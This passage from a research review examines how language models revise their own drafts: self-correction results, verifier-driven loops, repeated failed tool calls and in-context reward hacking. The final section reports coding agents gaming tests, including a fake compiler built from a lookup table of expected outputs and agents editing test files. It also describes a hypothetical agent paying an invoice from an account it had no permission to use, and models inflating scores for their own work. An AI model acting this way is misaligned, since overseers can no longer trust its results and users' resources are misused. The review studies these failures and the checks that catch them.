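| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 31.3% | 57.6% | 34.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% | 47.0% | 16.9% |

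The effect of reading a wrong draft is large for the open models and appears on nearly every test. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro it is small and inconsistent, and on one competition GPT-5 scored about one point higher after reading one. The results for these two models cover too few problems to show whether the strongest models still have a meaningful weakness.

Every draft was wrong, so these figures measure how often the model recovers from a wrong answer, not how often revision damages a correct one. When the first answer is wrong, the model is less likely to succeed if asked to revise it than if the software deletes the draft and asks again. But the software doesn't know which drafts are wrong, and correct drafts generally improved performance, so deleting every draft would lose that benefit.

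The researchers used the Game of 24 to see what the models were copying. In this game, the player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where they join. The tree edit distance counts the changes needed to turn one tree into another. After reading a wrong solution, models wrote expressions that were closer to it than the ones they wrote without seeing it. They reused part of its structure even when they didn't repeat its answer.

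Even when told that the draft was wrong and warned not to copy it, models scored well below their fresh attempts on most tests. Recognising the error themselves helped some models more than others. The Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than on fresh attempts, but GPT-OSS-20B, after correctly rejecting the draft, still reached only 28.5% on AIME 2024, compared with 51.9% from scratch. The two figures cover different sets of answers, because the 28.5% excludes every case where the model failed to spot the error. That exclusion should favour the model, so it is unlikely to explain the low score.

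Cheng and colleagues then ran GPT-OSS-20B in an ordinary refinement loop, where each answer, right or wrong, became the draft for the next round. Average accuracy over 16 runs declined gradually. Majority voting over independent answers became steadily more accurate with more samples, because independent answers don't inherit mistakes from earlier drafts. They chose this model because it suffered especially badly from contextual drag, so other models may not decline in the same way.

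Two remedies helped. In the first, the model wrote a general plan without seeing the draft, then used the plan to keep only the draft's useful steps. This raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on GPQA from 16.9% to 43.7%, close to the 47.0% of a fresh attempt. It also at least doubled the computation, so a second fresh attempt is an obvious alternative. The second was to fine-tune the model to start again whenever it judged a draft wrong. Accuracy after a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6% on AIME 2024 but only from 18.8% to 20.7% on AIME 2025, and the model became worse at using correct drafts.

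### Studies that found gains

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which compared correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven tests. The table shows average accuracy across several models. In chain-of-verification, the model writes questions to check its draft, answers them and revises the draft. In Reflexion, the model keeps written reflections on its earlier attempts; the version tested had no external tools.

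| Test | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Self-Refine | Chain-of-verification | Reflexion, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 18.6% | 16.5% | 40.7% | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| AQUA | 61.2% | 60.2% | 69.5% | 71.1% | 48.3% |
| MATH | 75.1% | 72.6% | 81.8% | 79.3% | 65.0% |
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 92.0% | 91.7% | 92.2% | 67.6% |
| HotpotQA | 80.8% | 83.3% | 85.5% | 83.0% | 69.5% |

Self-Refine and chain-of-verification beat the plain prompt on all five of these tests, while Reflexion without tools did much worse than the plain prompt on four of them. Procedures called "self-correction" can therefore improve or worsen results. The main results have no error bars, but gains that recur across several tests are probably not just sampling noise.

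Tie and colleagues also measured repair and damage rates for chain-of-verification with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three tests. The last column below uses the accounting identity to combine those rates with the model's accuracy under the plain prompt.

| Test | Initial accuracy | Repair rate | Damage rate | Implied change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | +18.8 points |
| AQUA | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | +0.2 |
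| HotpotQA | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | +0.2 |

Despite a repair rate of 52% and a damage rate of only 7%, correction leaves accuracy on HotpotQA almost unchanged. Nearly all the benefit for this model is on GPQA, where it started with many more errors. DeepSeek-V3's high initial scores left few errors to repair, which helps explain why it gained little from correction in this benchmark.

The initial GPQA scores are suspicious, though. GPQA normally offers four choices, so guessing should get about 25%, but six of the 11 models scored below that. Qwen2.5-72B scored 9.9%, and GPT-3.5 beat the much stronger GPT-4o. Unless Tie and colleagues removed the answer choices, something other than knowledge must have lowered the scores. A plausible cause is that the scorer couldn't read some first answers, in which case part of the 22-point gain from Self-Refine would come from fixing their format. The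 published results don't separate format fixes from better answers, so this is unconfirmed.

The starting prompt matters too. On GSM8K, asking the model to work step by step raised accuracy about as much as Self-Refine did, without any revision. If the first answer contains little reasoning, a revision loop may improve it only because the second request produces more reasoning. This can't explain the results on MATH or AQUA, where the step-by-step prompt did slightly worse than the plain one.

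The wording of the revision request may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Chen and colleagues told the model to keep its answer unless it found an error, which favours leaving the answer unchanged, whereas chain-of-verification makes the model answer new questions before it decides. But when they invited Qwen3.5-4B to derive its answer again, accuracy did not improve, although the model changed 2% to 3% of its readable answers, up from almost none.

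Faults are also easier to recognise in some tasks than in others. A model can often spot an insult by rereading its draft, but it may have to solve an equation again to detect a wrong solution. Lengthy answers about company accounts can contain both kinds of fault. Long and colleagues tested eight models on such answers and found that iterative refinement brought limited gains without external feedback, though it made the models' code run more reliably. When another model scores the answers, a higher score may also reflect that model's biases, including one towards its own style.

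### When repeated revision stops changing the text

Accuracy can level off over several rounds whether revision helps or harms. If the repair rate r and the damage rate d stayed the same in every round, accuracy would approach the break-even point r/(r + d) from above or below. With the earlier rates of 30% and 5%, that point is 85.7%. A model that starts at 60% would rise to 69%, 75% and 79% over three rounds, while one that starts at 90% would fall to 88.5%, 87.5% and 86.9%. Real repair rates probably fall over time, because the model fixes the easiest errors first, so accuracy may level off below 85.7%.

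Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, found that performance improved and then plateaued on six tasks, including reducing toxic language and social bias. They used Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, for text and GPT-4 for tasks with images. In every round, they repeated a general instruction, such as to avoid stereotypes. Performance typically levelled off after one round on multiple-choice tasks, but took up to about six rounds to level off when removing toxicity.

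Not all of this improvement came from revision. The model received the first instruction with the original question, before it had written a draft. On the social bias task and on a task of resisting attempts to defeat the model's safeguards, performance peaked in that first round and then stayed the same, which is evidence for a better prompt rather than self-correction. The gradual fall in toxicity over later rounds is better evidence that revision can work.

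Liu and colleagues suggest that the instructions activate moral concepts inside the model, which makes its output less variable until it settles. They measured how closely Zephyr's activations matched a direction associated with non-toxic text, and the match levelled off over the rounds. They call the effect irreversible, but it seems to depend on the latest instruction. When they inserted immoral instructions at rounds 2, 5 and 8, the activations immediately moved towards toxicity.

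When a model revises a text repeatedly, the wording can also become nearly fixed. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) treats each revision as a step from one version of a document to the next. At an exact fixed point, the model returns the text unchanged. This is rare in practice because a model may keep adjusting hyphens or punctuation. The paper therefore also defines approximate fixed points, where the length is stable and the edit distance between consecutive versions is small (few insertions, deletions or substitutions). Drafts approached these points quickly.

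A revision loop can stop when the edit distance between successive drafts is small, since further rounds with the same prompt will probably change little. A small distance doesn't show that the final text is correct or the best version, because a model can repeat the same wrong answer. Changing "$54" to "$45" barely affects the edit distance but makes a correct answer wrong, so a loop that handles facts or figures should compare them separately from the wording.

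## Revising with feedback from a reliable checker

A verifier is a check outside the model, such as a word counter, a compiler or a set of software tests, that reports whether an output meets its requirements. If a draft fails, software adds the verifier's report to the prompt and asks the model for a revision. This repeats until a draft passes or the model reaches the limit on revision rounds.

Unlike self-correction, a loop that revises until a reliable checker accepts the draft can't turn right answers into wrong ones, because it stops at the first draft that passes. A model that revises badly only wastes computation. This guarantee applies only to what the checker tests, so a word counter would accept a meaningless draft of the right length.

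When revision fails, the cause may be the feedback or the model. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models can keep giving wrong answers even after targeted critiques from a source with access to the correct answers. But a critic that has the correct answer may still leave something out of its critique. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, ruled out incomplete feedback by using requirements that a program can check completely. Their verifier reported every remaining fault after each draft, and the same rules determined whether the draft passed.

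### Cutting a paragraph from 120 words to 100

Suppose a paragraph has 120 words, the target is 100, and the text must keep the date "4 March". The verifier reports the current length, the target, how many words to delete (20) and any missing required phrase. The software sends the model the task, its full draft and this report.

| Response | Change in words | New length | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
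| Exact correction | −20 | 100 | None |
| Under-correction | −8 | 112 | 12 too long |
| No action | 0 | 120 | 20 too long |
| Error expansion, wrong direction | +10 | 130 | 30 too long |
| Error expansion, right direction | −50 | 70 | 30 too short |

"No action" means the word count stays the same, although the wording may change. A cut of 50 words goes in the right direction but overshoots so far that the error grows. Even a cut of exactly 20 words fails if it removes the date.

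If the model makes only 8 of the 20 deletions, it still makes progress, because the next report will list only 12. If it makes none, the next report will list the same 20, so the model has to respond differently to almost the same information.

### Results from 19 models

Jiang and colleagues tested three types of constraint, with 480 cases of each. Exact-length tasks set a target between 10 and 500 words and gave three to five words or phrases that the text had to contain. Lexical tasks required certain words, sometimes at a given position or at the end of a given sentence. Compositional tasks set the number of sentences and either banned certain words or limited the length of each sentence. Each model wrote its own first draft and could then revise it up to eight times. The table shows the share of cases in which a draft met every constraint.

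| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.1% | 42.9% | 86.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6% | 34.2% | 74.2% | 46.0% |
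| Qwen3 14B | 15.6% | 43.3% | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

The two strongest models almost always succeeded, so the paper's title describes the weaker ones better. Size was a poor guide to success: Llama 3.1 8B had a higher mean than both Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. But part of the ranking may reflect the setup. The researchers switched off the reasoning mode of local models that have one, which probably lowered Qwen3's scores. In a separate comparison, replacing Llama's own chat format with plain text lowered the 8B model's exact-length score from 79.0% to 47.7%.

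The means also combine skill at revising with skill at writing a first draft. GPT-5.6 Sol's first drafts already passed 96.5% of the compositional tasks. The exact-length results show revising skill more clearly because nearly all first drafts failed.

| Model | First draft | After 1 revision | After 2 | After 4 | After 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 96.0% | 99.6% |
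| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 12.5% | 25.8% | 56.5% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 3.1% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3% | 5.2% | 9.4% | 14.0% | 15.6% |

Even GPT-5.6 Sol needed at least two revisions on about two thirds of the tasks. Some of these successes might have come from repeated attempts alone. If every draft succeeded at the average first-draft rate, whatever the task, nine independent drafts would include at least one success on 38% of tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol, 27% for Llama 3.1 8B and 19% for Qwen3 14B. The true figures would be lower because tasks differ in difficulty. Feedback clearly helped GPT-5.6 Sol and Llama, but Qwen3 14B might have done about as well by starting over each time.

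### Different responses to the same report

Llama 3.1 8B revised more successfully than three other models even when they started from the same drafts. Jiang and colleagues gave pairs of models identical drafts for 240 exact-length tasks. Starting from Llama's drafts, Llama succeeded on 76% of tasks, Gemma 2 9B on 34%, Qwen3 14B on 17% and GLM-4 9B on 13%. Starting from GLM's drafts, Llama succeeded on 85% and GLM on 8%. Llama led by at least 42 percentage points in all six comparisons, so the quality of the first draft can't explain its lead.

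The researchers then measured single edits by holding each draft fixed and changing only the target, so that the report's requested change was 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words more or fewer. A response curve plots the median change in word count against the requested change, and it would be a diagonal line if a model made every change exactly. Curves from 24 texts closely matched those from 48 others for all ten models, two of which had no instruction training.

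When asked to add or delete words, Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90% of the time and left it unchanged 6% of the time. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 8B changed it in the right direction 47% of the time and left it unchanged 50% of the time. Qwen3 30B-A3B's median change was zero for every request from deleting 10 words to adding 20. Qwen3 32B sometimes deleted too many words and added too few, so corrections didn't become steadily more accurate as the Qwen models got larger.

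Llama also made more edits that increased the error than Qwen3 8B did (21% compared with 14%), but it succeeded far more often over eight revisions (79.4% compared with 9.6%). This is probably because even a bad edit produces a new draft and a new report, whereas taking no action leaves the model where it was. Gemma 2 9B succeeded only 29.6% of the time, even though its median changes were fairly close to the requested ones. The median doesn't show how much the edits varied, and the final edit has to be exactly right.

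Jiang and colleagues also used the curves to predict edits in the full loops. Predictions from each model's own curve were off by 15.5 words on average, compared with 17.5 for a single curve shared by all models. But for six of the nine models, predicting no change in length was more accurate than using the model's own curve. The curves describe well how a model responds to a fixed draft, but they are a weak guide to its edits later in a loop.

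Missing information doesn't seem to be why models fail to act on the feedback. In six models, a linear classifier applied to the activations at the end of the prompt identified whether the draft was too long or too short with 81% to 94% accuracy. But this doesn't show that the models use that information when revising.

### Repeated drafts and the effect of removing the dialogue

Models that kept failing usually repeated themselves. An exact copy of an earlier draft appeared in 85% of failed exact-length loops, 79% of failed lexical loops and 90% of failed compositional loops. Between 49% and 71% ended with three identical drafts in a row. Others alternated between two or more drafts, undoing each change in the next round.

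Repetition is a strong warning sign that a revision loop will fail. Jiang and colleagues studied 6,274 exact-length loops that had not succeeded after four revisions. After adjusting for the model, the size of the remaining error and several other factors, they found that the odds of later success for a loop made up entirely of repeats were 0.047 times those for a loop with none. If a loop without repeats had a 50% chance of success, one made up entirely of repeats would have a chance of about 4.5%. This association doesn't show that repetition causes failure, because hard tasks may lead to both.

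The researchers tested whether the earlier dialogue keeps a model stuck. They took exact-length loops in which a draft had just repeated and continued each one in two ways, once with all the earlier drafts and reports kept and once with only the task, the current draft and the current report.

Removing the dialogue raised the chance of writing a new draft at the next step by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 points for GLM-4 9B. Final success improved much less, from 9 to 18 of 83 loops for Llama and from 4 to 10 of 120 for GLM. Llama's gain had a p-value of 0.064, so it could be due to chance.

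Removing the dialogue had inconsistent effects on lexical and compositional tasks. Across nine combinations of model and task, it changed the chance of a new draft by between −61 and +36 points. This was partly because, when the model had returned its first draft unchanged at the first revision, removing the dialogue recreated the prompt that had produced the copy. This happened in 209 cases, and in 199 of them the model wrote the same draft again. Leaving these cases out changed Qwen3 14B's result on sentence-length tasks from a 32-point decrease to a 13-point increase.

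### Failed tool calls that models copy

Leaving a failed attempt in the prompt can also make the model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan (2026) studied this in tool calls (also known as function calls) in *Feedback That Backfires*. When a call fails, the software normally leaves it in the transcript, adds the error message and asks the model to continue. Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office, with tools for files, contacts and calendars.

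Gumaan measured each wrong call's probability before the attempt and again once the transcript contained the call and its error message. The probability rose on average for every model. Among four candidate calls, the failed one's share rose from 6% to 54%. Under greedy decoding, the models would have produced the exact failed call on 0% of items before the attempt and on an average of 19% after it. The rate after the attempt ranged from 0% for two models to 43% for the smallest.

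To separate the effect of the copied text from that of the error message, Gumaan replaced the message with a neutral note that the software had recorded the call. If p is the probability of writing the failed call, then

log p(error) − log p(before) = [log p(neutral) − log p(before)] + [log p(error) − log p(neutral)]

The first bracket measures the effect of the copied text, here the call in the transcript, and the second measures what the error message adds. The total averaged 17.4, with 14.5 from the copied text and about 2.8 from the error message. The message made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and its arguments again. In a second test, on short Python programs, error messages made repetition slightly less likely, as intended, but the copied text had a far larger effect.

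The correct call also became more likely, because it shares most of its text with the failed one. But its log probability rose by only 4.3, so the failed call still became more likely relative to the correct one.

Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work freely on 24 tasks with greedy decoding. The last column shows how many of its failed calls were exact copies of earlier failed calls.

| Change to the usual transcript or decoding | Tasks solved | Failed calls that were repeats |
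|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 31% |
| Instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Short description in place of the failed call | 33% | 16% |
| Failed attempt deleted | 33% | 80% |
| Exact repeats blocked during decoding | 42% | 8% |
| Description, with exact repeats blocked | 33% | 7% |

Deleting the failed attempt caused the most repetition because, as with the 199 repeated drafts, greedy decoding produces the same output from the same prompt. Blocking repeats worked as intended but didn't increase the number of tasks solved. In one case, the model kept the blocked call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. With the instruction, the model solved four more tasks, but repetition didn't clearly decrease, and 24 tasks are too few to show what caused the gain.

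These results may not hold for current large models, because the copying effect was weaker in the larger model of each family and the largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters. Contextual drag in much larger models is a reason to test them for the problem, but it doesn't show that they repeat failed tool calls.

### Gains from software tests

A failing test shows that a program is wrong, but not always why. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) gave four models test results for their solutions to problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. Each model had up to ten attempts per problem, and every prompt contained all its earlier solutions and their results. The researchers selected the 32 problems, out of 450, that the models had failed most often. DeepSeek-R1 solved none of these on its first attempt, but 68.8% within ten rounds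 in a run the researchers used to choose their sampling settings.

That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of feedback. Since the researchers chose problems that the models had failed, a second attempt would probably do better even without feedback. They also raised the temperature from 0.1 in the first test to 0.9 in the loop, which makes attempts more varied. Only a comparison with ten fresh attempts would show how much of the gain came from the test results.

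The results by type of error are more informative. The table counts an error as fixed if the next version passed more tests, even if it still failed some.

| Error | Content of the report | Fixed in Python | Fixed in Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile error | Error message | None occurred | 15 of 17 |
| Runtime error | Error message | 24 of 29 | 4 of 17 |
| Wrong answer | Failing input, expected output and actual output | 192 of 572 | 215 of 612 |
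| Too slow | Request to make the algorithm faster | 22 of 118 | 24 of 112 |

The Java figures don't support Zhang and Kothari's conclusion that runtime errors are among the easiest to fix. Slow programs may be hard to fix because they need a different algorithm, though the feedback also gave the model very little information. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1 wrote ten programs that were all too slow, and nine of them passed the same share of tests. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fixed 52% to 60% of wrong answers, compared with 24% to 31% for the other two models.

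Software porting provides better evidence because the researchers didn't select cases that models had already failed. *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 268 software packages that built successfully on one processor architecture but not on another. Of these, 163 built on x86 but failed on ARM, and 105 did the reverse. Six models each had three rounds to repair each package. After each failure, the model continued from its edited files, with the latest build log and a record of its earlier repairs. The table shows the share of packages repaired by the end of each round.

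| Model | x86 to ARM, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | ARM to x86, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.8% | 48.5% | 63.2% | 11.4% | 16.2% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.3% | 20.2% | 28.8% | 12.4% | 18.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 5.7% |

GPT-5 gained more in the third round than in the second, possibly because a build often stops at its first serious error, so fixing that error reveals the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing in one direction because, after the first round, it typically rechecked its files without editing them. Jin and colleagues ran all the models without extended reasoning, and newer models would probably do better. They also didn't test three fresh attempts, so the results show that extra rounds helped, but not that revision was the best use of them.

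### What to report, what to keep and when to stop

The verifier's report should describe every fault it can find, including its location and size where possible. A build log or failing test may show only one fault at a time, so the loop needs enough rounds to address them in turn. With small models, it also matters whether the error message quotes the failed call. In Gumaan's tests, including a second copy of the call made the model more likely to repeat it, while a longer explanation had no measurable effect on repetition.

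The next prompt needs the task, the current draft and the latest report. How much older dialogue to keep is less clear. In a test on 60 stuck loops, GLM-4 9B wrote a new draft 10% of the time with the full dialogue, 52% with only the latest earlier draft and report, and 67% with neither, but final success never exceeded 5% in any of the three conditions. A short record of earlier repairs, like the one in the porting benchmark, is a reasonable compromise because it avoids copying whole failed attempts. However, none of these studies compares such a record with a full history in large models.

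An exact repeat is a good point to restart, and software can detect one by comparing drafts. The new attempt has to differ from the failed one, for example by using a higher temperature, a different instruction or another model. Switching models looks promising because, in the fixed-draft experiment, Llama succeeded on most tasks when it started from GLM's drafts. Those were first drafts, however, so the experiment doesn't show that switching would help once a loop is stuck.

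The number of rounds should depend on the model and the task. At the fourth revision, Llama 3.1 8B solved 26% of the exact-length tasks it had not yet solved, and at the eighth it solved 9%. For Qwen3 14B, the figure fell from 4% at the second revision to almost zero at the eighth. On lexical tasks, most models gained little after the first few revisions. An operator can plot success by round on a sample of tasks and stop where another round would add too little to justify running it.

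Much longer loops rarely help a model that has stalled. Jiang and colleagues continued 144 failed loops, 24 from each of six models, for up to 32 revisions. Llama succeeded on 10 of its 24, while the other five models together succeeded on 2 of 120. Keeping the full dialogue in the prompt also limits how long a loop can run, and 18 of Gemma's 24 loops ran out of room.

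## When revision raises the score but not the quality

A program can count words exactly but can't measure whether an essay is vivid or an explanation is clear, so revision loops often use a language model to judge such qualities and return comments and a score. The score is an imperfect proxy for the quality people care about. Reward hacking means raising such a score without achieving what it was meant to measure. In-context reward hacking happens while a model works from feedback in its prompt, with no change to its parameters.

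### Why revision favours the judge's errors

A judge's score S is the true quality Q plus an error E. A loop that keeps every revision with a higher S does so whether the gain came from Q or from E. Suppose revisions change Q and E independently, each by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. Among revisions that raise the score by 2 points, the average real improvement is 1 point. Real improvements become harder to find as the draft gets better. If the standard deviation of the changes in Q falls to 0.5 while that of the changes in E stays at 1, the average real improvement for a 2-point gain falls to 0.4 points.

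Revision can raise the score without improving quality even if the model doesn't know about the judge's weakness. Only the judge's errors that differ between drafts matter. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a judge that adds the same number to every score. It still ranks all drafts correctly, so choosing the highest score does no damage.

A judge's preference for length can raise the score without improving the quality. In this invented example, the judge's score is the human rating plus one point for every 100 words. The first draft is already complete, and each revision adds 100 words of padding.

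| Draft | Words | Human rating | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Revision 1 | 200 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Revision 2 | 300 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Revision 3 | 400 | 5.2 | 9.2 |

If adding another 100 words lowered quality by a full point, the judge's score would not rise and the loop would stop. Someone who saw only the last column would think the text had improved steadily and then leveled off, although its human rating had fallen by 1.8 points.

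In practice, revision loops often improve quality at first. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how true quality rises and then falls as selection by an imperfect score gets stronger. It calls this pattern inevitable for a broad class of methods, including best-of-N. That claim needs qualifying, because the constant error in Wahi's example would never make quality fall.

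The same thing can happen when a loop revises a prompt instead of an answer. Wahi reports a revised prompt that raised the share of explanations a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by using the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes another case, in which a loop was rewriting the instructions of a model that rated code from 1 to 5. One revision replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the model's output, so it recorded a default rating of 3 for everything. Those 3s happened to be closer to the reference ratings, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop kept the broken prompt. An error in a shared prompt affects every later answer, but an operator can read the prompt and restore the old version.

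### Two studies from 2024

*Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024) had models repeatedly revise tweets to increase engagement from a simulated audience. Engagement rose, but so did toxicity. The study calls this kind of revision output-refinement, because only the text changes, and distinguishes it from policy-refinement, in which the model changes its plan for reaching a goal. For example, a model that has to pay an invoice might respond to an "insufficient funds" message by taking money from an account it had no permission to use. A judge that reads only the final report, "invoice paid", would find nothing wrong, so catching this requires a record of the model's actions. In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) found that reflecting on past scores can lead models to exploit flawed rewards.

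The tweet experiment measured harm to a second quality, toxicity, that the loop wasn't trying to improve. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested whether the score could diverge from the quality it was meant to measure. They took 23 college application essays written by people and had a model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, revise each one five times. The same model also judged the essays, scoring grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality from 1 to 10. Human annotators, three per essay, used the same rubric without seeing the dialogue that produced the essay.

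With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings and then levelled off, while the human ratings fell in the last round. The scores and ratings both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the human ratings of its later drafts improved.

An "offline" judge, which was the same model without the earlier dialogue, gave GPT-3.5's essays scores close to the human ones, so using a model as the judge wasn't enough to cause the inflation. When the author and judge roles saw the same number of earlier rounds, the gap between judge and human scores was clear, and it was larger with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant, but with only 23 starting essays, that doesn't show it had disappeared.

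Pan and colleagues suggest that the author and judge make the same mistakes because they are the same model. This can't be the whole explanation, since the offline judge was the same model too. They also didn't test an author and judge from different models.

### Tests on newer models

Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, because far stronger models have replaced the ones they used. No one seems to have repeated the essay experiment with human raters on models from 2025 or 2026. The newer evidence comes mostly from programming, where hidden tests can take the place of human ratings.

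In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave models wrong feedback. For each of 184 programming problems, they swapped the expected outputs of two tests, which made both tests wrong, and left the others correct. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed. A separate set of correct, hidden tests measured whether the program worked.

All six models tested, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, became less accurate over the rounds, and most had their largest drop at the first revision. Claude's accuracy kept falling, although it had kept improving on the unaltered problems. GPT-5 tended to satisfy whichever test it had seen last, so it often undid a bad change once correct feedback arrived. It made errors on 30 problems, compared with 57 for Claude.

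For most models, the most common error was reinterpreting the problem so that the wrong test seemed right. Writing a special case for the test was relatively rare. GPT-5 classified these errors, including its own, and agreed with the researchers on 47 of 50 examples. "Reward hacking" may be too strong a name for this behaviour, since a programmer would normally trust a supplied test too. Whatever the name, a loop with a faulty checker can turn right answers into wrong ones.

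*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 large programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system. The visible tests are correct but incomplete because they check each feature separately. Hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden one.

Coding agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on hidden tests was about 43 to 48 points lower with each of three search methods for controlling revisions. In the most extreme case, Codex wrote a "compiler" that stored the expected results of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search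 discarded it because its visible score was lower.

Further rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and in some settings the largest gaps widened. The gap also includes ordinary failures, because combining features is harder than implementing them separately. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. One database that passed every visible test and only 35% of the hidden ones had parts that worked individually but couldn't share information. The gap is therefore a poor measure of cheating, although it is a good measure of how much the visible score overstates quality.

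### Models that overrate their own revisions

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, compared models' scores for their own revisions with outside measures of quality. They tested six models on translation, writing a text with about 30 required concepts, and mathematics. The translation scale ran from −25 (very bad) to 0 (perfect).

One Yoruba sentence was about mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4 translated it as being about rats without diabetes that had developed the disease. Over two revisions, it changed "added" to "clarified" and then "elaborated", and made other small wording changes, but never corrected the meaning. GPT-4's score for its own translation went from −11 to −10 to 0, while the human score went from −11 to −12 and back to −11.

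A human rater then scored a sample of Yoruba translations from before and after ten rounds of revision. The table shows how far each model's average score exceeded the human rater's.

| Model | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 points | 14.6 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |

The human scores showed no measurable improvement in the translations. Revision did help on the concept task, where the share of GPT-3.5's texts that were complete rose from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round, though the model's own estimates rose much faster.

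The design may explain part of the inflation. The loop accepted a revision only if the model gave it a higher score, so it would tend to keep scores that were too high by chance. If quality never changed and each score had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest of 11 scores would be about 4.8 points too high on average. That would still mislead an operator, but it wouldn't come from the model favouring its own translations. Xu and colleagues also didn't measure whether each model overrated other models' translations by as much, so "self-bias" may partly be general leniency.

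Self-preference is the narrower tendency of a judge to favour its own outputs over those of other models. Because a judge that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the judge's scores for its own answers with trusted "gold" judgments of them. The direction of the bias also varies. In *UDA* (2025), models' ratings of their own answers to one set of questions ranged from 38% below to 90% above other judges' ratings of those answers, so an operator can't correct for the bias by subtracting the same amount from every model's score.

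### What the defences catch and miss

The easiest defence is to remove the earlier dialogue from the judge's prompt. This worked for GPT-3.5 in the essay experiment, but there is no comparable test on current models. Using a different model as the judge may also help. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), a model learned during training to exploit a small judge by writing long, repetitive replies. These replies were less effective against Claude 4.5 Opus, which had no part in the training. Claude was also a much stronger model, so its independence may not have been the reason.

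A separate judge can still mistake a plausible answer for a correct one. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that making the judge write its own answer first cut its rate of accepting wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. The answers came from a model that had trained against such a judge, so the 71.9% is probably unusually high. The remedy also works only when the question has a definite answer that the judge can work out. A separate judge won't catch errors it shares with the first judge, and once the loop selects drafts by the second judge's score, it will also favor drafts that exploit that judge's errors.

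Hidden tests are the best-supported check for software, since they exposed the fake compiler immediately. They catch only the faults they cover, and they lose their value if the operator keeps using their results to choose drafts. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that hidden tests added little to a judge model that looked for cheating. The two results are compatible because the failures were different. *EvilGenie* made it easy for agents to write in the expected answers or edit the test files, which leaves obvious traces, while most *SpecBench* failures were honest-looking code that didn't work as a whole.

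Moving more tests into the visible set gave mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap for the database task shrank from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the compiler task grew by 25 points.

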